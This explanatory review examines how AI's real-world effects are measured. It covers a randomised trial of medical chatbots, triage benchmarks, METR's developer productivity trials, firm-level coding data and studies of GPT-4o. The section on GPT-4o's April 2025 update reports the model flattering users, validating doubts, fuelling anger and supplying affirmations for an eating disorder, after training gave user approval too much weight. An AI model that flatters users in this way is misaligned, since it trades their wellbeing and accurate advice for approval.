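An expert quoted by Heise calls the comparison with the models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. The models did receive a complete case description prepared by doctors, which no patient would type. The scoring rule also favors long lists, since each extra condition adds another chance of a match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither objection affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, who read the same scenarios and answered the same questions. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that differences between these two groups come from who was in them.

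### How the correct answers got lost

Bean and colleagues found where the information was lost by searching each conversation for relevant conditions and comparing the result with the models' performance on the full text.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
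| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of what was needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

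Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two participants given the brain-haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between two very similar messages, but only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked about that, because patients often don't know which details matter and doctors are trained to interview them.

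The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, which it did in roughly two-thirds of conversations. Only about a third of participants' final answers included one. Even if all of those answers came from the chatbot, participants used its correct suggestions only about half the time.

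One reason is that the correct suggestions came mixed with wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones than if they had picked at random. Two participants appeared to rely on how human the chatbot seemed, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

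A chatbot could reduce the first of these losses by interviewing the user. The second depends on how the chatbot presents its conclusions, for instance whether it says which of several conditions is most likely or most dangerous. Researchers in other fields have tried showing people a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

### Exam questions and simulated users

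A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods would have predicted the result. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. For some scenarios, a model scored more than 80% on the related exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

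The other method used simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person in a test conversation. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, considerably better than people did. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

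A simulation that overestimates success could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results for each model:

human accuracy = constant + coefficient × simulated accuracy

A coefficient of 1 would mean that human accuracy rises by ten points, on average, when simulated accuracy does, while at 0 the simulation would not help predict human accuracy.

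| Model | Coefficient for course of action | Coefficient for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For the course of action, the simulation was weakly informative at best, and only the interval for GPT-4o clearly excludes zero. For relevant conditions, the researchers found no relationship. Each line is based on ten scenarios, so the intervals are wide and the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. However, all six intervals are well below 1. The experiment also tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, and a simulator that imitates patients better might be more informative. Developers and researchers who use simulated users on a large scale, for example to study chatbots' effects on wellbeing, would need to check them against real people in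 the same way.

Automated grading has similar problems. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had clinicians rate the output of two AI tools for emergency patients on 40 cases, then compared the ratings with automatic scores. A standard readability formula gave a better score to the tool with shorter answers, but the clinicians found the other one clearer, rating it 5.98 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.96. A language model acting as judge ranked the two tools in the same order as the clinicians overall, but its scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with theirs, at about 0.19 on average in absolute value. This may be partly because the clinicians gave one tool nearly full marks on many cases, which left little variation for a judge to match.

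### Newer models and real symptoms

The Oxford participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients have stronger reasons to describe their symptoms carefully and read the whole reply, but they may also be frightened or in pain, and nobody has written down the relevant facts for them. It is hard to know which of these differences matters most. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that a web search is less likely to turn up.

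The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better too.

No published trial has yet randomly assigned members of the public to consult a 2026 model or to do without AI. A trial in China had a similar design but used somewhat older models. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it was planned for 6,360 people, who each answered one of 48 written cases and then revised their answer using either DeepSeek or a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

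The largest study with real symptoms, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), compared different ways of running the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its top five included a diagnosis the participant had received from a healthcare provider. By this measure, the four versions' accuracy was about 28% higher on average than the basic version's. It made little difference whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or the model chose them itself.

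This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out. It is much weaker evidence about the other loss in the Oxford trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what users understood or did, and had no comparison group without AI. They also had to rely on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, although these resembled the rest in age, sex and type of illness.

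*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another Google system, AMIE, with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a clinic in Boston in 2025. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the visit. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, according to the patients' records eight weeks later. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Evaluators who didn't know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no control group. The supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient right after the chat, and the treating doctors received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment,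 so their diagnoses weren't independent of it.

Tests suggest that more recent models still don't interview patients by default. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent scripted messages in July 2026 to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each of the four scripts began with a vague complaint, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and revealed more worrying facts later. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this fell to 0 of 12.

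Even with the instruction, the models did not always ask the right questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which made the situation an emergency. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did when given the instruction. The study had no human participants and only four scripts, so it illustrates a weakness but does not show how often that weakness harms anyone.

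### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than necessary.

The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 versions of each. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The prompt also told it to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question.

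An error rate like the 51.6% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include. This one comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to just four case descriptions, which cover severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would have given a rate of 17% (33 of 192).

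In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the answer format contributed to triage failures. In their first study, which used cases they wrote themselves, models did 6.4 percentage points better with patient-style messages than with an exam-style prompt. The format had an extreme effect on one asthma case. Three of the five models chose the letter for emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 tries, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in prose. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that format rather than capability caused the failures, and that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

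The latest version withdraws that general claim. In a second study, the researchers gave the 60 original case descriptions to six models and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
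| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

Prose answers to patient-style messages now did worst. Two language models acted as judges and converted each prose answer into a letter, and this step seems to explain much of the difference. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the tested models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often scored such an answer as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All the prose answers that counted as under-triage received a C.

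Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results can't show that its rate of 51.6% was wrong. They asked for a new answer in each format, so a model may have changed its advice as well as how it expressed it. ChatGPT Health had made one error in four on the unvaried versions of the four emergency cases.

The two groups also disagree about the correct answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged. A clinician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma case was an emergency, because the patient had used an inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. If doctors disagree about the right answer, part of the measured error rate depends on which doctors were chosen to decide it.

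Other findings by Ramaswamy and colleagues don't depend on the letter format. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not check this because they tested only the models, and the banner is part of the product.

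Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient because it supplied clear clinical information, whereas the Oxford trial had shown that real users leave things out. Their critics reply that a chatbot in real use can ask for what is missing. About 60% of the prose answers made emergency care conditional on something the patient still had to check or report. The safety of such advice depends on whether patients follow it, and neither group studied patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose longer scripted conversations in which the model's questions get prepared answers. This would test the models more fairly, but the Oxford results suggest that people would still miss some of the advice.

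### When people and AI do worse together

The Oxford result fits a wider pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, which is a small effect.

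The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI reject some of its correct answers and accept some of its mistakes. The type of task also mattered. On decision tasks, combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing text or an image, than on decision tasks, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

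Medical self-assessment has both unfavourable features, since it is a decision and the models were much better at it than the participants. Even so, the Oxford trial turned out worse than the average experiment, because people with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one. One reason may be that the control group had search engines and the National Health Service website, rather than no help at all.

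Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. The Swedish breast-screening trial had a better result, but its software also selected which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so its contribution didn't depend entirely on one person accepting its advice.

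## Programmers working with and without AI

Software developers use AI assistants that suggest code as they type, and AI agents that carry out longer tasks with little supervision. Benchmarks usually judge this code by running automatic tests. But a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would reject about half of the agent-written code that passes one popular benchmark's tests, according to METR's *Notes*. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has also tried several times to measure how much time AI saves developers.

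### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported METR's first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that would take up to about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Afterwards, the developers recorded how long the task had taken, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

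Because the coin flip applied to tasks rather than people, each developer worked under both conditions, and differences between fast and slow developers largely cancelled out. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

effect = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI barred) − 1

An effect of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. By chance, the tasks done with AI could be harder or easier than those done without it, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

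Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a severe slowdown.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result, using screen recordings, interviews and data from the projects. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Several of the five were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other developers or later models. People who have spent years on a project probably have less to gain from an AI that has never seen it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial's models are far behind current ones, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI tools, but its design and findings about self-reports still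 matter.

### Fixing the tasks in advance

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made developers more productive, but some used artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for example, found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues consider that task unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the models' training data.

Other studies observed real work and counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes that another developer usually reviews). They found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise all of these counts without any more work getting done. For example, a developer might fix a bug with 40 lines of code in one pull request without AI, but use 90 lines across three pull requests to fix the same bug with AI.

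In METR's trial, developers described each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, so they could not divide the work differently afterward or save the tasks best suited to AI for when it was allowed. The only other way to finish sooner was to do worse work, but the projects' reviewers had high standards for the code they accepted.

### Perceived and measured time savings

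Before starting the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing them all, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The trial's estimate is that AI increased their time by 19%. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

The trial's data on time also came mostly from the developers, but they were answering a much easier question. Someone who has just finished a task can usually say about how long it took. To say how much time AI saved, they also have to imagine doing the task without it, because nobody does the same task under both conditions. The trial assigned tasks to the two conditions by coin flip, so the developers didn't have to imagine the comparison.

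Surveys have to rely on respondents imagining how they would have worked without AI, and they tend to produce large estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. The survey's respondents were mostly different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so the two results could both be right, but the survey data alone can't confirm the 1.3 figure.

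METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can address questions that experiments can't.

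Speed and value can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes the gain on old tasks, which people did before they had AI, from the gain on new tasks, which they do now, and expects the gain in value to lie between them:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a day analysing data. AI doesn't help with the analysis, but it can build an interactive chart in one hour that would otherwise take ten. The researcher now spends seven hours on analysis and one on the chart. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 17 hours, so the speedup on new tasks is 17/8, or about 2.1 times. The old tasks take as long as before, so the speedup on them is 1. If the chart is worth as much as two hours of analysis, the value of the day's work has risen from eight hours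 of analysis to nine, or about 1.1 times. Someone who surveyed the researcher only about how long the new day's work would have taken without AI would conclude that productivity had doubled.

People can also overlook the effort that working with an AI requires. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, compared the quality of finished work with the amount of text users and AI exchanged to produce it. They counted text in tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process, and gave the AI's tokens half the weight of the user's because reading is faster than writing. Among travel plans with the same top quality rating, the weighted total ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. Users' own ratings did not reliably identify the sessions that achieved good results with little interaction. These users were planning trips, analysing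 data or writing about research, so the results may not apply to professional programmers.

### Why the repeat broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. As before, they described each task before learning whether they could use AI.

| | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
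|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. In February 2026, METR said that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping, and that it would change the study's design.

The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

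This selection effect biases the estimate. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Six are routine, and AI saves a little time on them. The other four are long but well suited to AI.

| | Number of tasks | Hours per task without AI | Hours per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

All ten tasks would take 32 hours without AI and 16 hours with it:

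true effect = 16 / 32 − 1 = −50%

Now suppose the developer withholds the four long tasks to avoid the risk of spending 20 hours on them. The trial includes only the routine ones, which take 12 hours without AI and 10.8 with it:

measured effect = 10.8 / 12 − 1 = −10%

The coin flip can't correct this, because it makes tasks done with and without AI comparable only among those that developers submit. A larger trial wouldn't help either, because with thousands of such developers, the confidence interval would narrow around −10%.

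Tasks can also drop out of the data after the coin flip decides whether AI is allowed. Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the developer in the example submitted all ten tasks but abandoned the long ones whenever AI was barred, the average finished task would take 1.6 hours with AI and 2 hours without it. The trial would then measure a 20% saving, still far below the true 50%.

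METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the speed-up, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This is not certain, since the first trial had shown that such expectations can be badly wrong. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected, which limits the bias. METR also thinks, mainly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

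Measuring time had also become difficult, because a developer can give an agent a task and work on something else until it finishes, sometimes with several agents running at once. Suppose a developer could do a task by hand in an hour, but instead spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, waits an hour, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 67% less than by hand, but 80 minutes from start to finish, 33% more. Participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time in such cases.

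Some developers also said that with AI, their code differed in quality or they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. If so, spending equal time on two versions of a task doesn't mean equal productivity.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR considered several other designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder and require more people for an equally precise result. Giving everyone the same task is simpler but less realistic than letting developers bring their own work.

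Comparing people who use AI with people who don't may be losing its meaning as people get out of practice at working without it. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a task that took people eight hours without AI in 2024 and now takes them 20. It proposes comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next.

METR tried a design of this kind in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which appeared on 30 November. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run as fast as possible, and everyone had eight hours of active working time. On average, participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to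 reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight:

speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Participants in this pilot could not withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. The pilot counts only people's active time, so it excludes the hours when an agent works alone. A model could therefore appear faster just because it leaves people with less to do, even if they wait longer for the final result.

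The 1.8-fold speed-up is one model's advantage over another, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown in the 2025 trial, which tested AI against no AI. It also comes from a single task. A script's running time is easy to measure, so people and agents can try many changes and quickly learn which ones work. Much software work gives slower feedback, such as deciding which feature customers need. METR describes the study as a pilot of the method and published it in a series of notes that get less review than its main research.

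A natural experiment gave a less impressive result for the same model. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and during the interruption. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, projects merged (accepted) their pull requests at nearly the same rate. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, but starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

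The two results may be compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the gap in ability may have been smaller. Merging also depends on other people having time to read and approve the code, and a better model doesn't give them more time.

### More code, but not much more software

Researchers have no agreed measure of developers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five. Studies that set out to measure productivity mostly counted time or output, and much less often measured developers' satisfaction and wellbeing. Wittig and Mailach conclude that AI can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple answer for all settings.

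Estimates of how much AI helps programmers can vary greatly with the measure used. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. That would be a large gain, but the argument does not show that productivity rose eightfold.

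*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens between writing code and finishing software. It uses data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data cover code, reviews, meetings and project records, and come from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams.

The firms began using AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. If pull requests rose from 100 to 135 a month at adopting firms and from 100 to 110 at the others, the estimated effect of AI would be 25 pull requests a month. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by similar amounts without AI, so the estimate would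 be wrong if firms tended to adopt AI just before expanding. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which probably had little to do with a firm's growth.

| | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
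| Tasks and projects completed | small, not significant | small, not significant |

The increases in code are at the lower end of recent estimates, including Demirer, Musolff and Yang's. Chen and Stratton think this is probably because they measured adoption by firm, and developers at the same firm differ in how much they use the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in their project records. The data for agents rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed work, well below the 30% increase in lines of code. To check whether firms were making each task bigger instead of completing more of them, they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average had changed. They also found no significant effect on employment.

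They attribute the gap for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle at most 110. If agents help the team write 30% more, or 130 changes, it can still release only 110, so output rises by just 10% and another 20 changes join the review queue every week. If the agents' code also takes longer to check, the reviewers may handle fewer than 110, and output may not increase at all.

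The bottleneck may be temporary. Firms could assign more people to review, use AI to help, or decide that some changes don't need it. Most of the period Chen and Stratton studied also predates the strongest current models. Their results describe how firms worked after adopting these tools, and firms may get more out of the tools after reorganising.

A firm that judged its agents by the number of pull requests would see an improvement even if it completed no more work. If it also ordered its developers to double that number, they would have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The firm could check quality by counting how many changes it later reversed, but this would miss clumsy or unnecessary changes that nobody bothered to undo.

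Completing more work doesn't guarantee that more people benefit from it. People have limited time to try new software, so a firm that releases more of it may not gain more users.

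## GPT-4o and its users' wellbeing

People ask chatbots about personal matters that have no answer key, such as whether to end a friendship or leave a job. Developers often judge these conversations by users' approval, for example by counting clicks on a thumbs-up button. A click shows that someone liked a reply, but not that it did them any good, just as programmers' belief that AI saved them time did not show that it had. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, illustrates the difference. OpenAI has described what happened when it gave approval too much influence, and researchers have run two randomised trials in which people talked to GPT-4o for weeks.

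### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

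In training, OpenAI has a model write responses to many prompts, scores each response with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

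Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

frank reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering reply wins when w exceeds one third. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if users' tastes stay the same.

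OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try out each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update despite the testers' vague unease.

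By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

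The A/B test was accurate about what it measured, since the users in it apparently liked the update. Testing more users in the same way would only have made this result more precise. OpenAI said in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

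OpenAI published no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. It also didn't say how often expert testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If that happens often, a rule that lets their impressions block a launch will delay many good updates.

### Why people choose a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery directly, using three versions they made of an earlier release of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

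In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each version, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

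Another experiment split 1,364 American adults into four groups for three weeks. People in three groups had 12 conversations with one of the versions, and the fourth group had none. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison.

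The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction result compares two chatbots. That comparison doesn't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Flattery might matter less on other topics, such as holiday plans.

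Bad personal advice can have consequences outside the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites a study in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act for the benefit of others.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A month before the April update, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4o's effects on wellbeing, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to one of three types of conversation: a set personal topic each day, such as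 what they were most grateful for; a set impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology; or any topic they chose. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and socialising with family and friends on a scale from 0 to 5. They also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the same range for problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. The table gives the estimated differences in points at the end of the trial.

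| | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | no clear difference | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.03 | no clear difference | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

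The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups. All of the differences are small. The largest is −0.11 on a five-point scale, on which participants averaged only 1.45 after the first week. The direction was unexpected, since many people had assumed that a human-like voice would make users more dependent than text.

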